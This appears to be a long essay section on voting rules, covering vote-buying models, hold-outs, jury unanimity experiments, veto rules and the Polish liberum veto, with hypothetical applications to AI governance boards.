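Three neighbours own a green and decide by majority whether to sell it. A developer who plans to cover it with houses offers a very low price, and all three would be worse off if the sale went through. The developer privately promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the harm if that vote turns out to be decisive. If the other two vote the same way, a neighbour's vote changes nothing, so voting yes earns a penny. If the other two split, a yes vote decides the sale and the neighbour is fully compensated. Each neighbour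 therefore votes yes, no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays only three pence in bribes on top of the low price.

The trick works for a committee of any size and any threshold short of unanimity. Under unanimity every yes vote is decisive, so the developer must compensate every neighbour in full and will go ahead only if the project is worth more to it than the total harm to them. This is close to Wicksell's argument for unanimity, and it holds here even though the developer is trying to cheat.

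The scheme also works for a buyer who wants to block a proposal. Dal Bó notes that it succeeds even in a committee of two when the buyer needs only one vote. On a ten-member board under unanimity, a developer could promise each member a penny for opposing a new safety rule, plus full compensation if theirs is the only vote against. If all ten accept, no member's vote is decisive, and the developer blocks the rule for ten pence.

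Such contracts are complicated, and a buyer may have to use plain bribes that pay a fixed sum for a vote. Dal Bó finds that the buyer must then fully compensate one member for each vote it needs. The table applies both schemes to a ten-member board on which every member would lose 1 if the buyer got its way.

| Votes needed, of ten | Plain bribes: cost to pass | Plain bribes: cost to block | Decisive-vote bribes: cost to pass | Decisive-vote bribes: cost to block |
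|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 5 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 2 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 | almost 0 |

With plain bribes, unanimity makes it more expensive to bribe members to pass a proposal and cheaper to bribe them to block one. With decisive-vote bribes, unanimity is better than the other rules in the table without a trade-off, because blocking costs almost nothing under any of them.

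*Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) supports the idea that unanimity makes action expensive to buy. It assumes that bribes cannot depend on how other members vote, and that no member knows exactly how much the others dislike a proposal. Suppose three members vote by majority, and each would lose some amount between 0 and 1 if the proposal passed. A buyer who bribes only two must pay each 1 to be certain of winning, for a total of 2. If the buyer offers all three the same bribe, each thinks their own vote less likely to matter, and slightly more than 8/27 each is enough, for a total of about 0.89. Under unanimity the buyer would have to pay each member 1, for a total of 3. Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that under any threshold short of unanimity, the buyer should bribe at least about 1.5 times as many members as it needs votes, or everyone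 if the committee is too small for that. The more widely members differ in how much they dislike the proposal, the more of them the buyer should bribe, and if they differ enough, bribing everyone is cheapest, however large the committee. When the threshold is above half, each additional vote required makes capture more expensive.

A body can get some of this protection without unanimity. Dal Bó points out that if some members will never take a bribe, the threshold only has to be high enough that a buyer needs all the others. On a ten-member board with two incorruptible members, an eight-vote rule means a buyer needs all eight corruptible votes to pass a proposal, and blocking one takes three plain bribes instead of the one needed under unanimity.

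Another of Dal Bó's remedies lets members vote secretly on whether to require unanimity for a proposal before they vote on the proposal itself. Members who suspect a cheap bribery scheme can then make every vote decisive. This always prevents a briber from capturing the committee for free. But it prevents all harmful vote buying only if any one member can impose the unanimity requirement, and Dal Bó concedes that this gives each member a veto and would leave a real committee unable to do much.

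Conscience and reputation also raise the price of a vote, because a member who would be ashamed to vote for a bad proposal, or would lose their seat over it, needs payment even when their vote isn't decisive. Publishing votes makes members accountable, but it also lets a buyer see who voted as agreed and whose vote was decisive. In Dal Bó's model, secret voting is better when members care much more about the outcome than about how their own vote looks, most clearly in a general election. Published votes may work better for an AI board whose members represent constituents who follow the subject.

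In all these models, unanimity makes harmful action expensive to buy. This advantage disappears if the harm comes from inaction, because a briber then needs to bribe only one member. Foreign powers, for example, bribed single deputies to break up the Polish parliament.

### Hold-out and linked issues

A member can also exploit a veto without any outside buyer. Buchanan and Tullock compared each member of a group that requires unanimity to a monopolist. Chen (2019) shows how much this depends on being indispensable, using a model in which a leader buys votes one at a time with up-front payments. While the leader still needs every member approached, each receives full compensation. Once the leader can manage without any particular member, the remaining offers fall close to zero. Under unanimity the leader needs every member, so the offers never fall this way.

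A hold-out can demand more when the others want the decision more, even if it has no stake in the decision itself. This gives it a reason to tie its consent to other issues. Suppose ten governments need unanimity to adopt a system for reporting AI accidents. Nine would each gain 2 from it and the tenth would gain nothing. The tenth offers to consent if the others drop a complaint about its chip subsidies, and each of them would lose 1 by dropping it. They should accept, because each still gains 1 overall. If the rule required only nine votes, they could adopt the system and keep the complaint.

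If one of the nine copies the tactic and demands an unrelated concession that also takes 1 from each of the others, the remaining eight have nothing left to gain and the system fails. Either demand alone would have left the others with a gain. Each member who holds out also has reason to do it early, before someone else has used up the gains.

Linkage can also be an honest trade of votes, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a member is offering a trade or blocking a decision to extract a concession. India's veto of the investment agreement at the WTO, which had little to do with the agreement's content, is hard to defend as a trade. Other cases are less clear. According to an internal review quoted by Farrell and Simcoe (2009) in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, the IETF had no good way to deal with people who were obstructing progress while still hearing those with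 a genuine reason to reopen a decision.

In standards committees, members seldom settle such disputes with money. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that competition authorities might object if companies paid each other to accept a standard, and that payments would encourage companies to submit weak proposals in the hope of being paid to drop them. Vote trading is also difficult, because a company that gets its way now may later break its promise. Companies can sometimes compromise on the content, for instance by including optional features, but otherwise each side can only wait for the other to give up.

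### Who gives way first

Economists call this kind of hold-out a war of attrition. Farrell and Saloner applied the idea to standards committees in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (1988). According to Farrell and Simcoe, the model predicts that a committee is more likely than an open market to settle on a single standard, but slower on average. If the two sides are evenly matched, they would do better to toss a coin at the start.

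That result assumes that it doesn't matter much which proposal wins. Farrell and Simcoe let the proposals differ in quality, which only their sponsors know. When one side concedes, the committee adopts the other's proposal, of quality q. The winner receives Wq and the loser Lq, where W is larger than L because the winner has a head start or owns the patents. The sponsors' vested interest is

v = (W − L)/L

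A side that concedes gets a share of the quality of its rival's proposal, however good its own is. A side that holds out and wins gets a share of the quality of its own proposal. Sponsors of better proposals therefore gain more by waiting and concede later, so the better proposal wins.

Delay reduces the standard's value. If quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the share of the value that remains when a side with quality q concedes is (1 − q²)^v. If the winner gets twice as much as the loser, v is 1, and 64 per cent of the value is lost when the weaker proposal has a quality of 0.8. The waits are longest when both proposals are good, although the choice between them matters least then.

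Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral participant who doesn't know which proposal is better and can only decide when to end the contest by picking one at random. The table applies their formulas to the same spread of qualities. Each figure is the average quality of the chosen standard minus the value lost to waiting. Always choosing the better proposal immediately would score 0.67.

| Winner's share compared with loser's | Wait until one side concedes | Toss a coin at once | Wait, then let a neutral participant pick at random |
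|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 times | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 4 times | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Waiting works well when the sides have little at stake beyond the quality of the standard, but it is worse than a coin toss when their vested interests are large. The neutral participant improves on both waiting and a coin toss, and should step in sooner as vested interests grow.

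The timing depends on what holding out reveals about the proposals. Early on, a side with a poor proposal prefers to concede, because a rival that is still holding out probably has a better one, and the loser's share of that is worth more than winning with its own. Later, the only sides left are those that would rather win than concede, and further waiting sorts the proposals too slowly to be worth the delay. If the winner gets twice the loser's share, waiting stops being worthwhile when about 11 per cent of the value has been lost.

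The neutral participant could be a government agency with a deadline, a large customer, or committee members with no stake in either design. Farrell and Simcoe note that the American National Standards Institute doesn't let any one category of interest hold a majority on a committee, which leaves room for such members. They can break a deadlock only if the threshold is below unanimity, because under strict unanimity the losing sponsor can refuse the result.

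Tie-breakers carry risks too. Farrell and Simcoe warn that a formal coin toss could encourage poor proposals, and that a rule letting any two members decide would be easy to manipulate because sponsors usually arrive with allies. An outside interest would also know to try to capture whoever breaks the tie.

Committees can shorten the wait by reducing vested interest, for example by making the winner license its patents on reasonable terms or by starting before companies have invested in rival designs. In Simcoe's data on internet standards, stronger vested interests are also associated with slower decisions. Meeting more often probably won't help much if the delay comes from bargaining. In the model, more impatient sponsors settle sooner but lose the same share of the value, because they hold out until their losses from waiting are large enough to separate good proposals from bad. Users,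 who aren't represented on the committee, may care more about the delay than the sponsors do.

Real companies also differ in how badly they need a standard. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that small firms often want one more than large firms do, so waiting may favour a large firm's proposal whether or not it is better. If everyone expects one company to prevail, as computer makers may once have expected of IBM, the others may concede immediately.

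The model assumes that both sides prefer either proposal to having no standard. A developer that is happy to operate without a safety standard loses nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to concede, even to a proposal it knows is good. A neutral participant who chooses between rival drafts can't solve that problem unless the committee can adopt the chosen draft over the developer's objection.

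## Laboratory experiments on unanimous voting

In the models so far, members know what they want and vote accordingly. But many boards have to judge a fact, such as whether an AI system is safe to release, and each member holds only part of the evidence. Even members who agree on the goal then need a voting rule that combines what they know. Theorists usually study this problem using the example of a criminal jury. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that requiring unanimity can lead a jury to convict more innocent people than majority rule would, even though it lets a single juror prevent a conviction.

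### Why jurors might vote against their own evidence

Suppose half of all defendants are guilty, and each of twelve jurors privately sees one clue that is correct 70 per cent of the time. Every juror wants to convict if the probability of guilt is above one half. They vote at the same time, without discussion, and the defendant goes free unless all twelve vote to convict.

A juror whose clue points to innocence can change the verdict only if the other eleven have all voted to convict. If those eleven follow their clues, eleven clues point to guilt and one to innocence, and the odds of guilt are about 4,800 to one. The juror should therefore vote to convict.

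But if every juror reasoned this way, they would all vote to convict regardless of their clues, and their votes would carry no information. A juror with an innocent clue would then do better to vote to acquit. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's equilibrium, jurors with a guilty clue always vote to convict, and jurors with an innocent clue do so with a probability s that leaves them indifferent between the two votes.

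Let G be the probability that any one juror votes to convict a guilty defendant, and H the probability that the juror votes to convict an innocent one:

G = 0.7 + 0.3s

H = 0.3 + 0.7s

A juror with an innocent clue is indifferent if guilty and innocent defendants are equally likely to produce that clue along with eleven votes to convict:

0.3 × G^11 = 0.7 × H^11

So G/H must equal (7/3)^(1/11), about 1.08, which makes s about 0.82. The eleven votes together are then as strong evidence of guilt as a single guilty clue, just enough to cancel the juror's own clue. G is 0.947 and H is 0.877. The jury convicts a guilty defendant with probability G^12, about 52 per cent, and an innocent one with probability H^12, about 21 per cent.

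If seven votes are enough to convict, jurors can follow their clues. A juror's vote then matters when six of the other eleven vote to convict, so an innocent clue makes the evidence even and a guilty clue makes it favour guilt. The jury convicts about 4 per cent of the innocent and acquits about 12 per cent of the guilty. As the jury grows, both error rates approach zero under majority rule, but under unanimity they approach 23 per cent for convicting the innocent and 47 per cent for acquitting the guilty.

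The comparison depends on how much proof the jurors require. The table also includes jurors who will convict only if the probability of guilt is above 90 per cent, and eight votes is a suitable threshold for them.

| Jurors convict if guilt is more likely than | Votes needed, of twelve | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 4% | 12% |
| 50% | 12 | 21% | 48% |
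| 90% | 8 | 0.9% | 28% |
| 90% | 12 | 0.5% | 86% |

When jurors are demanding, juries that must be unanimous convict slightly fewer innocent people than juries that need eight votes, but they free three times as many guilty ones. On the same figures, a board that needs unanimity to approve a release would seldom release a dangerous system but would usually hold back a safe one.

The model also treats every failure to agree as an acquittal. Many real juries must be unanimous to acquit as well, and a split leads to a mistrial. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) adds mistrials and discussion to the model. In the example, a juror with an innocent clue can now affect the result if the other eleven all vote to convict or all vote to acquit. Given the juror's clue, the other eleven are more than twice as likely to all vote to acquit as to all vote to convict, so an honest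 vote is the better choice. However, honest jurors who never talked would reach a verdict only about 1 per cent of the time, so a rule that requires unanimity for either verdict depends on discussion.

### What laboratory juries did

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the model on juries of three and six. Subjects had to decide which of two jars the experimenters had picked. Each subject privately saw one ball from the chosen jar, in which seven balls in ten matched the jar's colour.

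For clues of that quality, the model predicts that under unanimity 31 per cent of jurors with a clue pointing to innocence will vote to convict in a jury of three, and 65 per cent in a jury of six. In the experiment, the figures were a little over a third and just under a half. People did vote against their own evidence, and more often in larger juries, though the increase was smaller than predicted.

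The verdicts fitted the model less well. For six jurors, the model predicts that juries will convict 19 per cent of innocent defendants under unanimity and 7 per cent under a majority rule requiring four votes. Yet the laboratory juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule.

Ordinary mistakes can explain the difference. Suppose each of six jurors follows the predicted strategy but casts the opposite vote by mistake 15 per cent of the time. Under unanimity, one mistaken vote to acquit is enough to free a defendant, so the jury would convict only about 10 per cent of the innocent, against 13 per cent under majority rule, but would acquit 78 per cent of the guilty, against 37 per cent. Guarnaschelli and colleagues account for both the votes and the verdicts with a model in which people usually pick the better option, sometimes err, and expect others to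 err too. The experiment therefore gives little reason to fear that unanimity convicts the innocent, and the harm of requiring every vote is that it blocks correct decisions to act.

*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found that jurors behaved significantly differently when they voted one after another than when they voted at the same time, although in theory the results should be the same.

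Guarnaschelli and colleagues also let some juries hold a non-binding straw poll before voting. If jurors want the same thing and report their clues honestly, the poll gives everyone the same evidence, so they agree on the verdict under either rule. In the experiment, the two rules performed about equally well when a poll came first.

Jurors in that experiment could communicate only through a straw poll, and they had no reason to disagree once they had seen the evidence. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, relaxed both restrictions. They compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity, and varied whether group members had common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the three rules produced clearly different outcomes, in the direction theory predicts. When subjects could exchange messages freely, the differences shrank considerably and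 decisions improved under every rule. Subjects mostly messaged the whole group and truthfully reported what they had seen.

### Whether members tell the truth

Goeree and Yariv's result supports unanimity, but theory gives a reason to doubt that it will hold everywhere. In *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (*American Political Science Review*, 2006), Austen-Smith and Feddersen ask whether members with different standards of proof will report their evidence honestly before they vote.

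Their example has three jurors. A cautious juror will convict only if all three clues point to guilt, and an eager juror will convict if at least one does. No juror knows the others' types. An eager juror whose clue points to innocence might think of telling the others that it points to guilt.

Under unanimity, a juror who is eager to convict loses nothing by falsely claiming that their clue points to guilt. If the other two clues point to guilt, the eager juror wants a conviction, and the lie may persuade a cautious colleague to vote for one. If they point to innocence, the eager juror can still block the conviction with a single vote to acquit.

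Under majority rule the lie can backfire. If the other two jurors are also eager and both hold innocent clues, they will convict when told that one clue points to guilt, and the liar can't outvote them. Telling the truth is the better choice if this outcome is at least as likely as the one in which the lie persuades two cautious colleagues. Together with the matching condition for cautious jurors, this means everyone tells the truth if the chance that any given juror is cautious is between 43 and 57 per cent when clues are right 70 per cent of the time, or between 26 and 74 per cent when they are right 90 per cent of the time.

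So majority rule does not guarantee honesty either, and it may stop working if members know each other's leanings. This is awkward for bodies that ask members to declare their interests before a debate. But Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove a general result that counts against unanimity in particular. Full honesty is possible under unanimity only if everyone knows that members would always agree once they had seen the same evidence, and in that case it is possible under any rule.

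People lie less than this theory implies. In *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees*, each subject could send one message before voting and knew that the others had different preferences. Most told the truth and voted with the majority of the announced clues. A more sophisticated minority lied consistently and voted in their own interest. Professional negotiators may well behave more like this minority.

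The theory also assumes that nobody can check what a member reports. If members can offer verifiable evidence, theorists find that unanimity instead draws out more information than any other rule, because a member who wants change has to convince every sceptic, and sceptics can treat silence as a bad sign. Unanimity may also encourage honesty by spreading responsibility. When people dislike voting for a particular outcome, majority rule lets each of them leave the unpleasant vote to someone else. Laboratory subjects in that position were more truthful under unanimity and more often made the best decision. Whether unanimity suppresses information therefore depends a good deal on what members can prove, since a member who shares test results that others can rerun has fewer chances to mislead than one who reports a private impression.

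### Majority rule with veto power

Under strict unanimity, a member with mild doubts can either go along with a proposal or block it. Laurent Bouton, Aniol Llorente-Saguer and Frédéric Malherbe have studied a rule that lets each member vote yes, vote no or cast a veto. The proposal passes if nobody vetoes it and more members vote yes than no. Each member can still block a proposal alone, but can also oppose it without vetoing it.

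*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) sets out and experimentally tests a model in which members share a goal and hold private clues, as in the jury example. In this model, the best outcome under majority rule with a veto is always at least as good as under unanimity or majority rule alone. Members can copy the best behaviour under majority rule by never using the veto, and the best behaviour under unanimity by never using the ordinary no. Because they share a goal, no member gains by departing from whatever behaviour serves the group best.

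How much the extra option helps depends on the evidence. If good and bad clues are equally reliable, nobody needs to use the veto. The twelve jurors could follow their clues, convicting 4 per cent of the innocent and acquitting 12 per cent of the guilty, as under the seven-vote rule, while each still held a veto.

The veto becomes useful when a bad clue is much stronger evidence than a good one. Suppose five people test a system separately. Each has a 40 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw if there is one, and a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm if the system is sound. One alarm should then be enough to reject the system, even if the other four testers found nothing.

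| Rule for five testers | Flawed systems approved | Sound systems rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 40% | 11% |
| Unanimity | 8% | 5% |
| Majority with veto power | 8% | 5% |

The majority figures already include strategic behaviour, since testers who find nothing sometimes vote no to make up for colleagues who can't veto. If they all voted according to their own test, a majority would approve 68 per cent of the flawed systems.

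Subjects voted without talking and earned a reward if their group chose correctly between red and blue. When the clues were equally reliable, groups using the veto rule did as well as those using majority rule and made about a third as many mistakes as those using unanimity. Nearly all the improvement came from approving good proposals that the unanimity groups blocked. When clues that a proposal was bad were much stronger than clues that it was good, the veto rule and unanimity performed about equally well, and both did much better than majority rule.

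The model also has a worse equilibrium. If all the other members use only yes and veto, a single ordinary no can't change the result, so no member has a reason to start using it. A committee that moves from unanimity to the new rule could go on voting as before.

Bouton and colleagues tested the same rule with different names for the votes, and the change substantially affected the results. In this version, known as unanimity with constructive abstention, members vote yes, abstain or vote no. An abstention has the same effect as an ordinary no in the original version, and a no is a veto. One reason the names matter is that some people vote for whatever matches their clue without thinking about how much weight the vote has. A member with weak evidence against a proposal may vote no in both versions, but under constructive abstention that vote blocks the proposal. In a 2015 article for the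 World Economic Forum, the same economists had recommended constructive abstention because it is simple. Their experiment is a reason for caution about that recommendation, at least where most objections are mild.

Existing bodies use similar rules. According to Bouton and colleagues, members of the United Nations Security Council argued intensely in its early years about being unable to dissent without vetoing, and the European Union allows constructive abstention in foreign policy. Neither version prevents captured members from blocking decisions. In the model, members who want the status quo for private reasons veto everything, as they would under unanimity.

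### Bargaining over money

In another group of experiments, subjects divide a sum of money instead of judging a fact. A randomly selected member proposes a division. If the proposal fails, the sum shrinks and the computer selects a proposer again. These experiments bear more directly on the costs of reaching agreement that Buchanan and Tullock described.

Suppose three people are dividing $30 and lose a tenth of the money each time a proposal fails. Someone who turns down the first offer can expect a third of the remaining $27, or $9. Under majority rule, the proposer needs only one supporter, so they offer one person $9 and keep $21. Under unanimity, the proposer must offer both of the others $9 and keeps $12. In theory, the first proposal passes under both rules, and unanimity only makes the division more equal.

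Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, found that real groups delay, and delay more under unanimity. This is partly because a proposal that needs every vote has more ways to fail. But individual subjects were also more likely to reject an offer under unanimity. A likely explanation is the monopoly that Buchanan and Tullock described, since refusing feels safer when the next proposer can't turn to someone who would accept less.

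In a second study, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) varied the size of the group. Larger groups failed to agree more often under both rules, and unanimity caused more delay in small and large groups alike. Against their expectations, the gap between the rules was no wider in larger groups. The repository version of the paper attributes the failures under unanimity and in large groups to the number of people who must agree, the many subjects who reject anything below an equal share, and proposers who ask for more in large groups.

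Kagel, Sung and Winter (2010), in *Veto power in committees*, found that committees in which only one member had a veto took longer to decide and reached less consensus than committees without a veto. The veto greatly strengthened that member's position when making proposals, and the other members were much more willing to compromise than the veto holder was.

This advantage is smaller when delay costs more. Sung (2007), in *Dissertation abstract*, describes a design in which a failed proposal shrinks the money by 5 per cent in some committees and by 50 per cent in others. In a three-member committee where a proposal needs two votes, including the veto player's, the veto player's expected share under the standard bargaining model is 84 per cent in the first case and 43 per cent in the second.

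Delay is sometimes the right choice. Suppose three people can divide 10 now or wait for a sum that will probably be 14. By waiting, each can expect about 4.7. Under majority rule, the proposer can pay one colleague 4.7 today and keep 5.3, so those two settle early and the third gets nothing. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to pay both colleagues and would keep less than 1, so the proposer prefers to wait. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* calls the early settlement "unjustified agreement" and contrasts it with "unjustified delay", in which a group fails to settle though it has nothing to gain by waiting. In experiments where the money can only shrink, every delay is a loss, so unanimity is bound to look worse than it would on a question where more evidence is coming.

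### Students, diplomats and company directors

Most subjects in these experiments are students playing for small sums, but the stakes may matter less than the difference in setting. The experimenter knows the colour of the jar and pays the group if it chose correctly. A body that approves a risky technology may not learn for years whether it made a mistake, and its members may never agree that it did. They can't learn from their errors as laboratory subjects can over many rounds.

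Laboratory subjects also represent only themselves, whereas a diplomat with instructions from a ministry may privately find the evidence convincing and still have to object. Goeree and Yariv's finding that talk makes the voting rule nearly irrelevant therefore probably applies best to groups of independent experts. Subjects can also talk freely, while members of a real committee need time and staff to explain complicated evidence. Experimenters have done much less work on groups that must spend time or money to communicate.

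Repeated dealings could push the bargaining results in either direction. Members who expect to work together for years have a reason to give way now in return for a later favour, which would shorten delays. They also have a reason to build a reputation for stubbornness, which would lengthen them. Students who never learn who their partners were can't trade favours over time or build reputations. They also can't demand a concession on a different matter, which is how some of the most damaging hold-outs work.

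The jury models assume that jurors receive their clues independently and that nobody has corrupted the panel. *When Consensus Acquits*, a theoretical paper, drops the second assumption. If an outsider may have captured the judges, a unanimous conviction is the hardest verdict to trust, because an honest panel with strong evidence and a captured panel look almost the same. A conviction with some dissent is better evidence that the judges were free to disagree. The best rule can then be to acquit when every judge votes to convict, which was the rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court. Experiments in which all subjects earn the same reward for the right answer cannot test how likely such corruption is.

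In Susannah Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), Feddersen cautions against abolishing unanimous verdicts on the basis of the jury model and describes new work on voters with ethical motives. He thought, though, that unanimity promoted discussion less well than some people had believed.

Experimenters can assign a voting rule, whereas governments and companies choose theirs, often because of how much they trust one another. A real body with a unanimity rule may be slow because of the rule, or because its members were suspicious enough to insist on it. Assigning rules removes this ambiguity, but it also leaves out how groups choose them. Hoffer and Niederjohn observe that only one earlier experiment had let groups choose their own rule, and it offered them only simple majority and unanimity. In their design, a group can choose anything from leaving the decision to a single leader to requiring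 everyone's agreement.

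## Historical record of states that decided unanimously

Some states have required unanimous decisions for generations, whereas laboratory groups last only an hour or two. The fullest record comes from the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, which covered much of eastern Europe until Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it between 1772 and 1795. For about a century, any one deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could use the liberum veto (Latin for "free veto") to end a session and cancel everything agreed in it.

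### From objection to veto

Only nobles, around a tenth of the population, took part in politics, and the law treated them all as equals. They elected deputies at local assemblies, which often told the deputies what to accept and refuse. Outvoting a deputy therefore meant overruling the nobles of his district, who were legally equal to all the others.

For a long time the Sejm dealt with dissent by persuasion. Zielińska, in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, describes how deputies in the early sixteenth century sometimes went back to their voters for consent, and how the unconvinced often fell silent to avoid blocking the others. If a province held out, the law bound only the provinces that had accepted it. Choińska-Mika, in *Zgoda wszystkich czy arytmetyka?*, argues that the "consent of all" did not then mean unanimity. Deputies weighed opinions instead of counting them,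 and could decide over the protest of one person or a group, much as the IETF's chairs can today.

Even when an objection succeeded, it blocked only the contested item. Czapliński (1970), in *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research*, quotes a diary of the 1611 session whose writer watched clerks cross out and tear up the contested laws at the end, while the other 140 stood. Of the 69 Sejms between 1572 and 1652, excluding those that elected kings, only 11 passed no laws.

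The law limited sessions of the Sejm to six weeks, and an act of 1633 forbade extensions, but the Sejm regularly extended its sessions anyway to gain time for compromise. On 9 March 1652 the deputy Władysław Siciński objected to a further extension and left. The presiding marshal suspended the debate and had people search for him. Two days later he gave up and closed the session, which had passed nothing. Siciński's veto set a precedent, but it was narrower than its reputation because he had objected only to the extra time. Choińska-Mika points out that the law was on his side.

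In 1661 Prince Bogusław Radziwiłł arrived near the end of an extended session of the Sejm and threatened to break it up unless deputies dropped a measure against the Arians, a Protestant minority. The deputies had already agreed to the measure, but they gave way, and the session went on to pass 143 laws. A few years later, supporters of Jerzy Lubomirski, a magnate whom the Sejm had condemned, tried to rescue him by insisting that a single protest must count at any stage of the debate. The doctrine remained after the dispute ended. In 1669 a deputy broke up a session in its fifth week, before its legal time limit. In 1688 the Sejm collapsed before it had elected a marshal.

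By then the laws of a session counted as a single whole, so an objection to one brought down all the others. This made holding out far more powerful. A deputy with one local grievance could threaten to block the army's pay, and the other deputies had to decide whether to give in or let the army go unpaid.

### How often sessions failed

By a commonly cited count, about 150 Sejms met between 1573 and 1763. Of these, 53 passed no legislation, 32 of them because of the veto. Historians' work on individual reigns allows a rough check of this count. The first five rows of the table give Zielińska's figures for broken sessions, and the last two come from Perłakowski's (2021) session-by-session account in *Between Liberty and Crisis*.

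| King | Sessions | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sigismund III (1587–1632) | 37 | 6 |
| Władysław IV (1632–1648) | 15 | 3 |
| John Casimir (1648–1668) | 20 | 7 |
| Michael (1669–1673) | 6 | 4 |
| John III Sobieski (1674–1696) | 12 | 6 |
| Augustus II (1697–1733) | 19 | 12 |
| Augustus III (1733–1763) | 14 | 13 |

That makes 51 failures in 123 sessions. This count leaves out the years before 1587 and the gaps between kings, so the total of 53 looks about right. Historians differ slightly on the numbers. Czapliński, for example, counts five broken sessions under Sigismund III.

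The figure of 32 is less certain, because it depends on what counts as a veto. Augustus II called off one session when he fell ill, and another ended when he died. In 1746 opponents of an army reform prolonged the debate until time ran out, then refused to let anyone bring in the candles needed to continue after dark. That session failed without a formal veto because those present treated one faction's refusal as final.

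### Foreign money

Kosińska's *Liberum veto jako narzędzie wpływu obcych mocarstw na sprawy Rzeczypospolitej* traces how foreign powers learned to use the veto in the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth. Until 1718 Russia dominated the Commonwealth mainly with troops, and it generally wanted sessions of the Sejm, the parliament, to succeed because it needed them to ratify treaties. That year Augustus II tried to escape Russian control, and the tsar ordered his envoy to break the Sejm by any means. The envoy spent heavily on bribes but failed because the king and the deputies were united.

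Russia then withdrew its army. It offered magnates support in their quarrels with the king and built up a group of paid agents. In years when the Sejm met, it set aside about 20,000 roubles for bribes, along with furs, jewels and other gifts. Its agents stretched out debates or hired someone to break the session. The next three Sejms failed.

From 1720 Russia and Prussia also signed a series of treaties agreeing to preserve the Commonwealth's constitution. Prussia supplied money and helped conceal Russian involvement, so it is hard to say which power broke which session. France joined in 1729, hoping that a paralysed Commonwealth would be more likely to elect its candidate as the next king.

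The deputies who broke the sessions gave other reasons, including a customs duty, a disputed estate and the choice of marshal. Reformers also broke sessions. In 1754 the Czartoryski family, who wanted to restrict the veto, had the Sejm broken to protect their share of a large inheritance. Their relative Stanisław Poniatowski broke the session of 1762, two years before he became king.

In Poland, bribing one deputy was rarely enough to block the Sejm, although models of vote buying suggest that under unanimity an outsider need bribe only one member. Mindaugas Šapoka explains in *Liberum veto*, an article on the Lithuanian history site ldkistorija.lt, that an objector had no hope of holding out without powerful protectors. Friends would hurry him out of the hall while other deputies searched the city for him, sometimes with guards on the gates. The Sejm might ignore an objector from a minor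 district. Russian and Prussian bribery failed again in 1724 and 1726, the second time partly because the two countries' envoys did not cooperate. Bribes worked best when a domestic faction already wanted the session to fail.

### Why nobles defended it

The nobles feared that the king would buy a majority. He controlled appointments to office and leases of valuable crown land, and could offer them to anyone whose vote he needed. Andrzej Zamoyski, who urged the Sejm in 1764 to adopt majority voting, conceded that this danger explained why earlier generations had tolerated the men who broke up sessions. According to Zielińska, the belief took hold after 1652 that the lone objector might be the only deputy the king had failed to corrupt.

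The nobles had good reason to worry that a king could buy enough votes to pass what he wanted. Czapliński studied about twenty sessions and concluded that kings could probably always raise a majority with material rewards, as Robert Walpole later did in the British Parliament. The veto protected the nobles against this, but it left it cheap to bribe someone to block a measure. When they settled on the rule, they were thinking only of the king as a possible buyer.

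John C. Calhoun, the American senator who wanted the slaveholding states to be able to block federal laws, later admired the veto. *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule* quotes a passage expressing amazement that a system giving every deputy a veto could exist at all, and adds that the system lasted about as long as the United States has so far. But that span combines two periods, and for much of it objections struck out single laws and most Sejms finished their work.

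### Ways around it

The Commonwealth always had one lawful way to suspend the veto. In an emergency, nobles could form a confederation, a sworn league that decided by majority, and a Sejm held under a confederation also decided by majority. The most productive session of the Saxon period, in 1717, followed a confederation and months of talks. It gave the army a permanent budget for the first time. When reformers in the 1740s planned a confederated Sejm to abolish the veto, the Commonwealth's neighbours threatened war.

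The chance for reform came in 1764, after Augustus III died. Russia backed the Czartoryskis' candidate for the throne and had troops in the country. Many deputies left in protest, and about 80 of 300 stayed to pass reforms that included majority voting on financial and military matters. Kosińska says the Czartoryskis got this past Russia by trickery, while one envoy was ill and his successor was still inexperienced. Catherine II then had opposing senators seized in Warsaw and taken to Russia, and in 1768 she forced through a treaty that restored the veto and made Russia guarantor of the constitution.

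Catherine II supported the liberum veto for purely practical reasons. In 1773 Russia wanted the Sejm to ratify the first partition of Poland, and a deputy named Tadeusz Reytan tried to stop a confederation from forming for that purpose. Kosińska calls this perhaps the only attempted veto that fitted the ideal of one honest man among the bribed and frightened. Russia demanded that the Sejm ignore him and threatened to abolish the state if it didn't.

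The last escape from the veto was the Four-Year Sejm, which met in 1788. According to AGAD (2022), the Polish state archive of historical records, deputies formed a confederation on the second day, so the veto did not apply, and they passed around 500 laws. One was the constitution of 3 May 1791. Article VI reads "we abolish, and utterly annihilate, liberum veto" in the translation that the Sejm Library reproduces. It also abolished confederated Sejms, since majority voting had made them unnecessary. Russia invaded the following year at the invitation of Polish opponents of the reform, and the constitution was in force for less than 19 months. In 1793 another confederated Sejm, under threat from foreign troops, ratified the second partition.

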